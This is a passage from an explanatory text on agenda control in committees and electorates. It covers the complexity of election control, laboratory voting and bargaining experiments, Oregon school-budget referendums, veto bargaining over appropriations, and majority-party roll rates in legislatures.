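(The candidates' names are added here.) Suppose the committee votes on Ann against Cat, then the winner against Ben, then the winner of that vote against Dee. If all four stand and the voters look ahead, Cat wins. If Dee stays out, Ann would beat Ben but Cat would lose to him, so voters 1 and 2 back Ann in the first vote and she wins. Dee therefore stays out if she prefers Ann to Cat. If Ben also prefers Ann to Cat, none of the four candidates gains by changing their decision to stand or stay out. The committee then elects Ann, although all three voters prefer Dee.

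A fixed amendment agenda protects far-sighted voters from such results only among the options on its list, and Dee isn't one of them.

### How hard it is to find the right list

A setter who wants to add or remove options has to work out which ones. In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked whether this calculation could be hard enough to protect an election. They studied a chair who knows every voter's ranking and wants a particular candidate to win, and who tries to bring this about by changing who stands or who votes.

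*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* sets out the three categories that researchers now use. A voting rule is *immune* to a type of control if that control can never achieve the chair's aim. It is *vulnerable* if control can succeed and a fast method can always tell whether it will. It is *resistant* if control can succeed but telling whether it will is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. *Anyone but Him*, by Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, extends the analysis to a chair who only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning.

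| What the chair does | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds options to elect a favourite | Resistant | Immune | Immune |
| Adds options to block a rival | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Deletes options to elect a favourite | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Deletes options to block a rival | Resistant | Immune | Immune |

"Condorcet" here means a rule that elects the Condorcet winner and otherwise elects nobody. Extra opponents can never turn a loser into a Condorcet winner, so adding options cannot elect a favourite. To elect one by deletion, the chair simply removes every option that beats or ties with it. She blocks a rival by adding any option that the rival fails to beat, but she can't do so by deleting other options, because a Condorcet winner stays one. (The chair may not delete the rival itself, which would make the task trivial.)

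Under *approval* voting, each voter approves as many options as she likes, and the one with the most approvals wins. The results in the table assume that adding or removing an option doesn't change which of the others a voter approves. That is doubtful if people tend to approve options that look good compared with the alternatives.

The "resistant" ratings that make plurality look like the safest rule in the table mean only that some large cases are hard to solve. The young Tideman could solve a case of plurality control in his head because he had one rival to beat and knew whose friends would vote for whom. Difficult cases involve many possible spoilers, each of whom takes some votes from the rival and some from the controller's favourite.

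Control is usually hard to compute only when there are many options, but it can be hard with few voters. Under Copeland's rule, which scores options by how many others they beat, *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) reports that control by deletion is NP-complete (among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check) with only six voters. But if a drafter has 20 options to choose from, a computer can try all 524,288 possible lists that include her favourite. Even with many more options, NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, and typical cases may be easier. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, cites experiments in which computers often efficiently solved practical examples of election problems thought to be hard.

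Hardness is a poor guide to which procedure is safer. Yang found that working out which options to add or delete is easy under the amendment procedure but can be hard under the successive procedure, which stops at the first majority. Yet the successive procedure gives a setter who controls only the order at least as much power as the amendment procedure does. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, showed that this holds for far-sighted voters whatever majority a proposal needs.

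Finding the best order is easy under both procedures if voters are sincere and the setter knows their rankings. For the successive procedure, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2017) show in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* how to build the agenda from the back. The setter puts her favourite last, then repeatedly adds to the front any option that no majority prefers to everything already behind it. If no remaining option qualifies, no order makes her favourite win. Suppose three members rank the options A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B, and the setter wants B. She puts B last, C before it and A first. Only one member prefers A to both of the others, so A fails. C then fails too, and B wins, although A is the Condorcet winner.

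An earlier, 2015 version of the same paper tested these methods on 135 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library. In the 108 sets with three or four options, reordering could elect, on average, 15.7% of the options that had originally lost under the successive procedure, and none under the amendment procedure. In the 27 sets with more options, the figures were 8.1% and 3.5%. The setter usually failed because no suitable order existed, so being able to search for one easily did not help.

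The zero for the amendment procedure implies that all 108 of the smaller sets had a Condorcet winner. Reordering the options could not have changed the result under that procedure, but a drafter could have changed it by cutting the list to two options and leaving out the Condorcet winner. With three options, one of the other two can win on such a shortlist. With four, at least two of the other three can win, depending on which pair the drafter chooses. Across the 108 sets, an average of at least 58% of the other options could therefore have won on some such shortlist.

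## Laboratory experiments on agenda control

The calculations on real rankings assumed that members vote exactly as their rankings imply and that the setter knows those rankings. In a laboratory, an experimenter can largely guarantee that the setter knows them. She pays each committee member a different amount for each possible result, so she knows what everyone stands to gain, and then observes what they propose and how they vote.

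### The flying club

One of the earliest tests of agenda control began with a large flying club's meeting to choose its fleet of aircraft. Preliminary meetings had cut the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club was going to meet once and decide by majority vote. Michael Levine and Charles Plott were members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, as they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978).

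Members can't vote on hundreds of fleets two at a time, so the agenda has to sort the fleets into groups for them to choose between. A simplified example with 100 members shows how much the sorting can matter.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All small planes | Mixed fleet | All large planes |
| 35 | All large planes | Mixed fleet | All small planes |
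| 15 | Mixed fleet | All small planes | All large planes |
| 10 | Mixed fleet | All large planes | All small planes |

The mixed fleet is the Condorcet winner, beating all small planes by 60 votes to 40 and all large planes by 65 to 35. If the chair first asks whether the planes should all be one size, and members vote for whichever answer includes their favourite fleet, yes wins by 75 to 25. Small planes then beat large ones by 55 to 45. If the chair instead first asks whether to buy only large planes, no wins, and the mixed fleet wins the second vote.

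But members could also vote to avoid their least favourite fleet, in which case all 100 would reject a fleet of one size at the first question. The chair's plan works only if more than 50 of the 75 members who want a single size vote according to their favourite. Plott and Levine therefore treated each member as using one of several decision rules with some probability. A setter can then predict how a large group will vote without knowing how any one member will.

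The club's decision went the way Plott and Levine had planned. One meeting is weak evidence, since the same fleet might have won under another agenda, so they also ran several series of laboratory experiments. They concluded that the club's decision could not be dismissed as accidental. They claimed only that an agenda can control a decision in some range of circumstances, and they did not know how wide that range was. In the fleet example, the agenda would not control the decision if members were far-sighted, because they would see that voting for a single size would lead to small planes and would choose the mixed fleet by 60 to 40.

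### Committees where anyone may propose

Plott also ran experiments without a setter. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, asked groups of five to choose a point on a blackboard. Each member earned more the closer the result was to her own ideal point. Anyone could propose a new point, a majority could adopt it, and voting went on until a majority agreed to stop. Groups finished at or near the Condorcet winner when there was one. When there was none, the results were much less scattered than some of the theory had suggested.

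Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, repeated the experiment with 245 students in 49 groups, and varied who could end the voting. A computer chose a member at random to make each proposal. A member earned $18 if the group chose her ideal point, and less the further away it finished. In the first arrangement, member A's ideal point was the Condorcet winner. Members B, C and D were between 15 and 47 units from A, and member E was 131 units away. These were the average results for that arrangement:

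| How voting ended | Distance from A | Distance from E | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority voted to stop | 7.7 | 134.9 | 7.8 |
| Time ran out after 15 minutes | 22.6 | 131.7 | 11.7 |
| E decided | 52.7 | 80.0 | 32 |

A single unusual group accounts for most of the 22.6. Without it, the timed groups finished an average of 4.4 units from A.

In the second arrangement, Dougherty and colleagues moved A's ideal point by 15 units, which left no Condorcet winner. By McKelvey's theorem, a series of majority votes could then lead to almost any point. But the groups that voted to stop finished an average of 16.1 units from A's old position, and the timed groups an average of 11.2 units. With no setter choosing the proposals, all 24 groups, including those where E decided when to stop, finished on a Pareto-optimal point, 15 of them in the uncovered set and seven in the yolk.

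Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, found much the same with committees of five at computers and groups of 35 using paper forms. The results were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with it when the experimenters changed the members' preferences. Groups could still keep replacing one option with another inside that area. The uncovered set can be large, though, so we may not learn much from a result near it about how the members reasoned.

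Some groups seem to have been looking for a fair result. In the second arrangement, one group of five voted unanimously in the first round for a point well away from the centre, and three members then voted to stop. Under the payment formula, that point paid each member between about $4.50 and $7.20. At A's old position, three members would have earned around $13 each and E less than $2. A and C, two of the three who voted to stop, gave up about $6.50 and $9 by not moving there. In *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* (2021), Jan Sauermann objects that empirical work on the uncovered set leaves out such motives by assuming that voters are purely self-interested.

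Repetition may also move committees away from the Condorcet winner. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had committees with fixed preferences make many decisions. The results moved further from the Condorcet winner as the experiment went on. Whether there was a Condorcet winner again made no noticeable difference.

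### Control over stopping and order

Member E, in the last row of the table, controlled when voting stopped, which is one of the setter's powers. She could not choose the proposals, and the experimenters never called her the chair. Even so, this power moved the average result more than 50 units towards her ideal point. A result 80 units from that point paid her about $4.20, compared with $1.60 for one 133 units away.

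Theory predicted that these groups would stop somewhere on the line between A and E, and on average they finished 8.4 units from that line. In the second arrangement, theory predicted that the groups would end exactly at E's ideal point, because from any other point E and two other members could all gain by moving. The groups finished 108 units from E's ideal point.

Members who used this power more did not do better. In the second arrangement, groups that voted for longer tended to finish further from E. One E won the first-round vote with a proposal close to the line between her and A, but let the voting continue. The committee moved close to A in the next round and largely stayed there for the rest of the 60 rounds. The experimenters had to halt four of the groups, including hers, at least an hour and 20 minutes after the start.

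The setter in the theorems knows what will pass next, but a chair who has to guess can easily lose a good outcome by trying for a better one.

Control over the order of votes also has mixed effects. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy studied committees that accepted or rejected a known series of proposals one at a time. Members traded votes, supporting someone else's early proposal in the hope of getting support for their own later. This trading favoured early proposals, and chairs who controlled the order arranged it to suit themselves. Members did little to punish them, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did. A chair may therefore be able to keep her advantage partly by supporting the proposals of members who supported hers.

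### A single offer

The group that distorted the 15-minute average was the only one of 17 timed groups to try the strategy recommended in theory. The computer chose member E to make the first proposal. He waited until time had almost run out and then proposed his own ideal point. The others could only accept it or keep the starting point, which was worse for all of them. Theory predicts they will accept, but A, C and D voted no.

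Player A later wrote that letting E win after making everyone wait was "utterly repulsive to me", and player D called the vote "spite". E had correctly calculated what A, C and D would each gain, but they refused anyway. By the payment formula, the refusal cost A about 80 cents, C about 60 cents, D about 10 cents and E about $15.60.

E's late proposal turned an open committee into one with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested such a monopoly directly. They found that the setter could bargain with the voters but could not simply impose her favourite among the options that beat the default.

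A more recent experiment helps measure the gap. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had students at the University of California, Irvine, and Caltech divide a prize in groups of three. In the simplest version, one student proposed a division, which needed two of the three votes to pass. If it failed, the proposer and one other student each got 5% of the prize, and the third got 90%. The other student with 5% would therefore accept a much smaller share than the third would. Theory predicts that the proposer offers that student exactly 5%, gives the third nothing and keeps 95%.

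Almost all proposers who tried to buy just one vote chose the right person, but they paid more than theory predicts. When a proposal passed, the proposer's share averaged 70% at Caltech and 61% at Irvine.

This was sensible, given how the others voted. The paper's estimates imply that a student offered the predicted 5% would accept about half the time at Caltech and a third of the time at Irvine. She would lose nothing by refusing, since she would get 5% anyway. Offers of about a quarter of the prize would pass more than 80% of the time at both universities. A proposer did best by keeping 76% at Caltech and 73% at Irvine.

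Voters in this version cared about their own share, and the inequality of the whole division had no measurable effect on their votes, so fairness doesn't seem to explain the refusals. They wanted more in return for their support. A voter who gains nothing from a proposal, like the deciding voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, has little reason to accept it, and a setter who can't be sure of her vote has to offer more.

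Other experiments tested ways to weaken a single setter's monopoly over the agenda. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, put competing setters before committees of three and found that duplicating the setter's role was not enough on its own. Eavey and Miller (1995), in *Subcommittee Agenda Control*, gave different setters control over different issues. If setters ignore one another, this should produce the kind of result the roads and schools committee reached by changing one budget at a time. Instead, the setters bargained across issues, so dividing the agenda doesn't guarantee that the issues will be decided separately.

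### Adding rounds

Agranov and colleagues ran the 2025 experiment mainly to see what happens when the proposer's power depends on voters looking ahead. They added a second and then a third round. A proposal that passed ended the game. If it failed, the next round began with a new proposal, and the defaults applied only if every round failed.

In the two-round version, the students who would propose first and second each had a default of 5%, and the third student had a default of 90%. Working backwards shows that the third student's vote is the easiest to win in the first round. If there is a second round, its proposer will win the first proposer's vote by offering 5%, keep 95% and give the third student nothing, so her large default never comes into play. She should therefore accept almost anything in the first round, which lets the first proposer take essentially the whole prize.

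The three-round version set all the defaults to zero. In one form, everyone learned who would propose next before voting on the current proposal. The last proposer can take everything, because a failed vote leaves the others with nothing. In the second round, a student who knows she won't propose last expects nothing from waiting, so she will vote yes even if offered nothing, and the second proposer can also take everything. By the same reasoning, so can the first proposer.

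In the experiment, the first proposer's average share fell with every extra round.

| Rounds | Theory | Caltech | Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 70% | 61% |
| Two | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Three | 100% | 50% | 43% |

These figures cover first proposals that passed. Between 33 and 57 students played each version at each university, in groups that changed after every game. Each student played a version 15 or 20 times, and the table uses only the second half of the games, which limits the effect of beginners' confusion.

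In the two-round version at Irvine, 74% of proposers tried to buy a single vote, and nearly two-thirds of those chose the wrong student, the one with the small default, who was about to become the next proposer. Caltech students made this mistake only 12% of the time. Habit may explain part of the error, because the students had just played the one-round version, in which the student with the small default did have the cheaper vote.

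With three rounds, students mostly stopped looking for a weak partner to exploit. When the first and second proposers were different people, 60% of first proposals at Caltech and 83% at Irvine divided the prize equally, either among all three students or between two of them. In the one-round version, the figures were 15% and 14%.

Advance notice of the next proposer should have helped the first proposer a lot. Without it, each student expects a third of the prize from the next round, so the first proposer must offer a third for a vote and can keep only two-thirds. At Irvine, the first proposer's average share was 43% with advance notice and 41% without.

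### Why equal offers can pay

Agranov and colleagues argue that equal division becomes attractive when people can't tell who is strong and who is weak. Suppose a proposer has no idea how much another student will demand, and thinks that every minimum from nothing to the whole prize is equally likely. If she offers one student a share x and the other nothing, the proposal passes with probability x. She gets 1 − x if it passes, and expects some amount d from later rounds if it fails. Her expected payoff is

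x(1 − x) + (1 − x)d.

The proposer's expected payoff is highest when she offers x = (1 − d)/2, where d is the share of the prize she expects from later rounds if her offer is rejected. She should offer half if she expects nothing from later rounds, and 40% if she expects 20%. A proposer who doesn't care about fairness would therefore still offer an even split or close to it.

Under the same assumptions, the proposer gives up little by dividing the prize equally among all three students. If the other two students' demands are independent, at least one of them accepts a third of the prize with probability 5/9. If later rounds are also worth nothing to the proposer, she expects about 0.19 of the prize, compared with 0.25 from splitting it with one person. Even a slight preference for fairness could make up the difference.

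The voting gives this explanation some support. By the paper's estimates, a weak partner at Irvine who was offered 40% while the proposer kept 60% would accept 97% of the time in the one-round version but only 28% of the time in the three-round version. Offering 50% in the three-round version would raise acceptance to 76%. Inequality had no detectable effect on votes at either university in the one-round version, but it had a clear effect in the three-round version.

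Equal offers were therefore close to the best that proposers could do, while offers based on the theory would have done badly. Across all versions, proposers' typical offers earned between 77% and 95% of what the most profitable proposal would have earned, given how people voted.

A fixed taste for fairness can't easily explain these results, because the students showed so little of it in the one-round version. But the three-round version also had defaults of zero for all three students, so they looked equal at the start, which may have made an equal split seem natural. Comparing the one-round and two-round versions avoids this problem, because both used defaults of 5%, 5% and 90%. The proposer's share still fell by about ten percentage points at each university from one round to two, although equal offers at Caltech rose only from 15% to 25%. So complexity probably explains part of the change,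 but its effect may be smaller than the comparison between one round and three suggests.

Earlier experiments on two-person bargaining had mixed results. In 1985, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found that adding a second round made outcomes less equal. Agranov and colleagues point out that two people bargaining don't have to work out which partner is weaker.

None of these experiments reproduces the setting of the real-time theorem, in which a single setter makes every proposal. The closest case is the three-round version when the first proposer learned that she would also make the second proposal. The share of equal offers then fell from 60% to 32% at Caltech and from 83% to 71% at Irvine. Students with more control over the agenda tried to use it, but they took far less than the whole prize, which they could get in theory.

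### Small payments and student committees

Refusing a setter's offer costs voters little in most laboratory experiments. The three students who voted against E lost a total of $1.50. Voters who reject a school budget may lose much more, which could make them less willing to punish a greedy setter. Fiorina and Plott compared high and low payments in 1978 and found considerably different results. They doubted that researchers could learn much about politics from experiments with little or no money at stake.

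The setter's skill also matters. Caltech students, who have much higher average scores in mathematics, found the weak partner more often and kept more of the prize. Experienced legislators with staff to advise them might do better still. But the Caltech students fell well short of the prediction in the one-round version, which required almost no foresight. A skilled setter also needs voters to understand how weak their position is, and her skill doesn't ensure that they do.

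The experiments are better at showing where a theorem's assumptions fail than at estimating a setter's power outside the laboratory. Dougherty and colleagues had only eight or nine groups for each combination of rules and preferences, so one angry committee could change an average fivefold. They also banned discussion, which real committees rarely do. Their comparison is still unusually well controlled, because the computer assigned ideal points at random and groups with the same ideal points differed only in who could end the voting. A town that gives its council chair more power usually differs from its neighbours in many other ways.

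## Evidence from referendums and legislatures

Romer and Rosenthal proposed in 1978 to test their model on Oregon's school districts, whose defaults had little to do with present demand. Each district could levy a certain amount every year without a vote. School officials who wanted more had to put a proposal to a referendum, and if voters turned down every proposal, the district had to manage on the amount it could levy anyway. Slightly simplified, this default was

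base × 1.06^(year − 1916),

where the base depended on what the district had spent in 1916.

A district with a base of $10,000 could levy about $247,000 in 1971 without voter approval, while a district with no base could levy nothing. If voters could choose freely among budgets, the size of the base should not affect their choice. If officials made take-it-or-leave-it offers, districts with small bases should spend more.

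### When the default would close the schools

Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. Officials' first proposals averaged $957 per pupil, and the defaults, including state aid, would have paid for about half of that. They estimated how proposals varied with the default, controlling for family income, the tax cost to a typical household and the number of pupils per family.

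The default budget mattered most where it was too low to keep the schools open. Ladha and colleagues put that threshold at about $211 per pupil, and estimated that districts with defaults just below it proposed spending 14.3% more than districts with defaults just above it. Their model assumes that how far the default falls below the threshold makes no difference, since the schools would close either way.

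When the default was already above $211, doubling it was associated with proposals about 14% higher, whereas under the simple formula a higher default always means a lower budget. Uncertain turnout could explain this, because officials lose less from a failed vote when the default is high, so they can risk proposing a bigger budget. Or perhaps the towns that spent heavily on schools in 1916 still cared more about them in 1971, which would make the setter's power look smaller than it was. Either way, the Oregon figures are much stronger evidence that officials gained from the threat of closure than they are for the exact formula.

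Voters also seem to have thought the default was worse than it was. Spending rose by about a dollar for every dollar of state aid, with no cut in local taxes, as if voters didn't know the aid existed. A district with a local default of $150 and state aid of $229, for example, could have kept its schools open without a vote, but voters who overlooked the aid would have expected them to close. However, Ladha and colleagues inferred this ignorance from spending, without asking voters what they knew.

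Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. In the model of repeated votes described earlier, the setter starts with a high proposal and then lowers it. But of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 put the same budget to voters again and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%.

Many of these nearly unchanged budgets then passed. Turnout tended to be higher when they did, and in some districts the number of No votes fell even though more people voted. Ladha and colleagues suspected that some voters changed sides as closure came nearer. They also cite Daniel Rubinfeld's survey of a Michigan district that rejected a budget and then passed an identical one after more women with school-age children turned out. A second vote may therefore have helped officials by making their threat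 more believable. The original model leaves out this effect because it treats turnout as random and preferences as fixed.

### Taking the threat away

Some of the threats were real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported in September 1987 that schools had closed nine times since 1976 because voters refused to fund them. In May 1987, voters approved a "safety net", which Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures* describes as letting districts levy up to the last amount voters had approved. A district that lost its referendum could then keep operating on roughly the previous year's money.

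The safety net changed the default while the voters and officials stayed mostly the same, which gave researchers a better test than comparing districts. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

Voters used their new freedom quickly. By late September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts were on the safety net, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Hillsboro's voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and all sports. Mathis (1989) reported in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that 48 districts were on the safety net by May 1989. One, in Josephine County, had no music, art or physical education teachers and had temporarily stopped all its school buses.

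The safety net froze spending in dollars while costs rose, so these cuts don't show that voters had wanted so little all along. Suppose that the median voter's ideal budget is 100 and officials had won 120 under the old threat. Under the new rule, 120 is the default, and no increase can pass at first. With inflation of 4% a year, the budget's real value falls below 100 in the fifth year, and only then will a majority vote for more. Until then, the old threat still keeps the budget above what the median voter wants. Later, voters may have to approve increases just to keep real spending from falling.

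A default based on past levies also gives officials who expect it a reason never to let the levy drop, because a low levy reduces what they can collect if voters reject a later one. Gresham and Oregon City had used other funds to hold down their levies the year before the safety net began. When voters rejected their new levies, both fell back on those unusually low amounts.

The change also affected the whole state at once, after several years of a weak economy and growing resistance to school taxes, so the safety net may not explain every rejected levy. The safety net didn't last long enough to separate its effect cleanly from these other influences. In November 1990, Oregonians approved Measure 5, which limited property taxes and made the state more responsible for school funding. Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022) recalls that three days before the vote, Portland's superintendent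 had said he would have to send dismissal notices to everyone in the district. Voters passed the measure anyway, and such a warning gives officials little influence if voters don't believe it or don't mind the consequences.

### Other school districts

*Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) studied Oregon from 1981 to 1986. It found that large districts used low defaults and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted, which is consistent with what Ladha and colleagues had found about the threat in 1971. But these districts also used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, whereas Ladha and colleagues had found that officials could quietly add the aid to their budgets.

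*Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) also found a difference by size among 544 New York districts. Large districts behaved like the budget-maximising setter, while small ones came closer to the median voter's choice. Officials in small districts may have less power, or they may share the median voter's views. Spending figures alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a setter who shares the median voter's views proposes the median budget however bad the default is.

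Researchers also see only the proposals that officials decide to make. Wisconsin limits how much school districts can raise, and a board that wants more has to call a referendum, which it may not do if it expects to lose. *The Political Economy of Voter Support for School Property Taxation* (Amiel, Knowles and Reschovsky, 2016) therefore modelled both the decision to hold a referendum and the vote itself, and found that some characteristics of the median voter affected whether boards called one. So voters can restrain a setter without voting against her, and a high success rate may mean that boards are cautious rather than powerful. The 1971 Oregon sample has a similar gap because it leaves out districts that managed without a vote that year.

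### Congress and the president's veto

In Oregon, officials made an offer that voters could accept or refuse. Congress makes the president a similar offer when it funds federal agencies. In *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, Kiewiet and McCubbins worked out when the president's veto should affect the final amount.

If Congress and the president can't agree before the financial year begins, an agency's money formally runs out. In practice, Congress passes a stopgap measure. For over a century, these measures usually let an agency spend at last year's rate or the rate in the new bill, whichever was lower. Because this default is usually low, a president who wants to spend more than Congress gains nothing from a veto, though one who wants to spend less may gain something.

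Suppose that the default is 80 and the median member of Congress wants 100. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes, and the member whose vote would complete that majority wants 84. She would accept anything up to 88 instead of the default. If everyone judges by distance, the model gives these results:

| President's ideal | Congress passes | Why the president doesn't veto |
|---|---|---|
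| 120 | 100 | He prefers 100 to 80 |
| 85 | 90 | He is indifferent between 90 and 80 |
| 70 | 88 | Congress would override him |

The president who wants 120 can ask for as much as he likes, and Congress still passes 100. Between 1948 and 1979, presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills, none of them because it provided too little. (Jimmy Carter vetoed a public works bill in 1978 that spent less than he had requested, but he objected that its projects would cost more in the long run.)

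To test the model, Kiewiet and McCubbins compared presidents' requests with final appropriations for 43 agencies from 1948 to 1979. When the president asked for no more than Congress gave, a 10% higher request went with an appropriation about 10% higher. When he asked for more than Congress gave, a 10% higher request went with an appropriation only about 4.6% higher. Congress's own politics also mattered more in the second case. There, a ten-point rise in the Democrats' share of the House Appropriations Committee went with about 2% more money for an agency, while in the first case it made almost no difference.

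Kiewiet and McCubbins predicted the asymmetry but not the 4.6%, because in the pure model a president who wants more money has no influence through the veto. They point out that presidents can also trade favours or appeal to the public. Congress may also learn something from a request about what an agency needs. To decide who wanted more, the researchers had to compare the request with the final appropriation, which is what they were trying to explain. They used statistical corrections for this, but described their substitute for the president's request as only adequate. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than a change of default like Oregon's.

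If funding really fell to zero, the House Appropriations Committee could get the rest of Congress to accept almost any bill. Kiewiet and McCubbins interpret the stopgap formula as insurance against this kind of extortion. No law required the formula, and Congress could have abandoned it at any time, whereas Oregon's voters had to change the state constitution to get similar protection.

### Party control and roll rates

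In the US House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in books published in 1993 and 2005 that the majority party acts as a cartel, keeping off the agenda any bill that would pass against the wishes of most of its members.

A majority party is *rolled* when most of its members vote against a measure that passes anyway. Its *roll rate* is the share of votes on which this happens. Cox and McCubbins's theory implies a rate close to zero. In Congress, the majority party was rolled on fewer than 0.5% of final votes on bills between 2013 and 2021, according to *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner 2023).

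However, a low roll rate doesn't show that the leaders are blocking anything. Suppose a chamber's policies lie on a line, with the chamber's median member at 50 and the majority party's median member at 60. If a policy is now at 65, the chamber would vote to move it to 50. The party's median member would vote against this, because 65 is closer to 60 than 50 is, and would do the same for any policy between 50 and 70. Leaders who control the agenda can keep these policies where they are by refusing to hold a vote. But if no current policy lies between 50 and 70, the majority party will never be rolled, even if its leaders have no power.

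Changes in legislative rules provide a better test. Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins studied two states that changed theirs. According to Shor and Kistner's account of the study, the majority party was rolled more often when the rules guaranteed every bill a vote in committee and, if it passed there, a vote on the floor. Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman compared all the states in 1999 and 2000 and found lower roll rates where the majority party chose committee members and committees could block bills. This comparison is less convincing than the study of rule changes because states with different rules may also have different politics.

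Rules can't fully explain how often majorities are rolled, because the rate also differs by party. Shor and Kistner analysed more than 687,000 floor votes in the 50 state legislatures from 2011 to 2023. Democratic majorities were rolled on about 0.4% of votes and Republican majorities on about 1.6%. The gap also appeared within most of the states where control changed hands. In New Hampshire's House, the roll rate was 4.5% under the Republicans, fell to 0.9% when the Democrats took over for 2013 and 2014, and rose to 20% after the Republicans returned.

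Republican majorities were rolled more often when their members disagreed more with one another. They were also rolled more often in chambers where the parties were further apart, although one prominent theory of party power predicts that leaders gain control as the parties move apart. Shor and Kistner don't have a full explanation, but their figures suggest that formal power over the agenda helps leaders much less when their own members are willing to vote with the other side.

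Roll rates are calculated from votes, so they exclude bills that die without one. Shor and Kistner's data include just over a million bills, and more than half never came to any vote. Leaders blocked some of these, and others died because hardly anyone wanted them. Roll rates can't distinguish between the two, although leaders use most of their blocking power before any vote takes place.

### Who may amend

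The House majority also controls which changes members can propose. Under a structured rule, members may offer only amendments on an approved list. The House Rules Committee draws up the list in coordination with the majority party's leaders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* explains. The full House then votes on whether to accept the rule. Largely unrestricted amendment was once fairly common, but Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* reports that the committee essentially stopped allowing it under the last four speakers, three Republicans and one Democrat.

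The vote on the rule gives ordinary members some bargaining power. If centrists in the majority party vote against the rule, the leaders lose their control over amendments. *The Cost of Majority‐Party Bias* tests whether leaders win these votes by letting centrists offer amendments of their own, using every amendment that the Rules Committee considered for structured rules between 2005 and 2010. The results were mixed, but moderates in the majority often did receive such concessions, so leaders seem to keep their control partly by sharing it with them.

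Members of the minority party may have some influence too. Jenkins, Monroe and Provins (2023), in *Toward a theory of minority-party influence in the U.S. Congress*, look for it in votes on amendments, which most research on party control had neglected. House members can also bypass the leaders with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if 218 of the 435 members sign it. According to Bloomberg Government, members from both parties did this more than once in late 2025. Such petitions are hard to organise, and a member of the majority party who signs one publicly defies her own leaders. But the possibility of a petition limits how long leaders can hold back a bill that a determined majority of the House wants.

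### Chairs and donors

If control of the agenda is valuable, the people who hold it should benefit from it. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler (2016), in *Cardinals or Clerics?*, tested this by comparing how much federal money went to the constituents of members of Congress before and after those members gained or lost a post. Comparing chairs with other members would be a weaker test, because a member who becomes a chair may already be unusually skilled.

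Members brought home little extra money by sitting on a powerful committee. Chairs of the Appropriations subcommittees were the exception, but they gained only from the programmes that their own subcommittees funded. This pattern fits agenda power well. An ordinary committee member has a vote, while the chair has more control over the draft, but only for her own subcommittee's programmes.

Donors appear to value such posts as well. Alexander Fouirnaies (2018), in *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, found that US state legislators attracted more campaign money when they held positions with control over the agenda. But donations show only what donors expect, and donors can be wrong. A chair may also raise more money because she asks more often or people are afraid to refuse her. Berry and Fowler's spending figures are closer to evidence of actual power, but they concern money for particular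 districts, which one person can influence more easily than a major law.

### Why legislatures look stable

All these studies describe bodies that behave quite predictably. In 1981 Gordon Tullock asked why legislatures don't constantly overturn their own decisions, even though McKelvey's theorem might suggest they would. He answered that members trade votes. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast replied that legislatures constrain majority rule by dividing subjects among committees, restricting amendments, and letting committees decide whether to open a subject at all.

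An outcome that survives because of such rules is called a *structure-induced equilibrium*. The roads and schools committee reached one at (0, 0) when it could change only one budget at a time. Suppose members may change both budgets together, but only voter 1 may introduce a bill. She already has what she wants, so she introduces nothing. The other two both prefer (2, 2) but never get to vote on it. The result looks like agreement from outside, although a majority is dissatisfied.

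William Riker accepted that rules can produce stability but doubted that they could do so for long. Legislators choose their own rules, and members who keep losing have a reason to change them, so disagreement about policy should turn into disagreement about rules. This sometimes happens, as it did in the two states that guaranteed votes on bills. But members who want to change a rule usually don't know every decision it will affect, and a rule can be hard to change even when a majority dislikes its latest result. Congress's stopgap formula lasted over a century even though an ordinary majority could have departed from it, perhaps because members valued knowing what the default would be more than winning any one dispute about it.

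### Riker's cases and Mackie's reply

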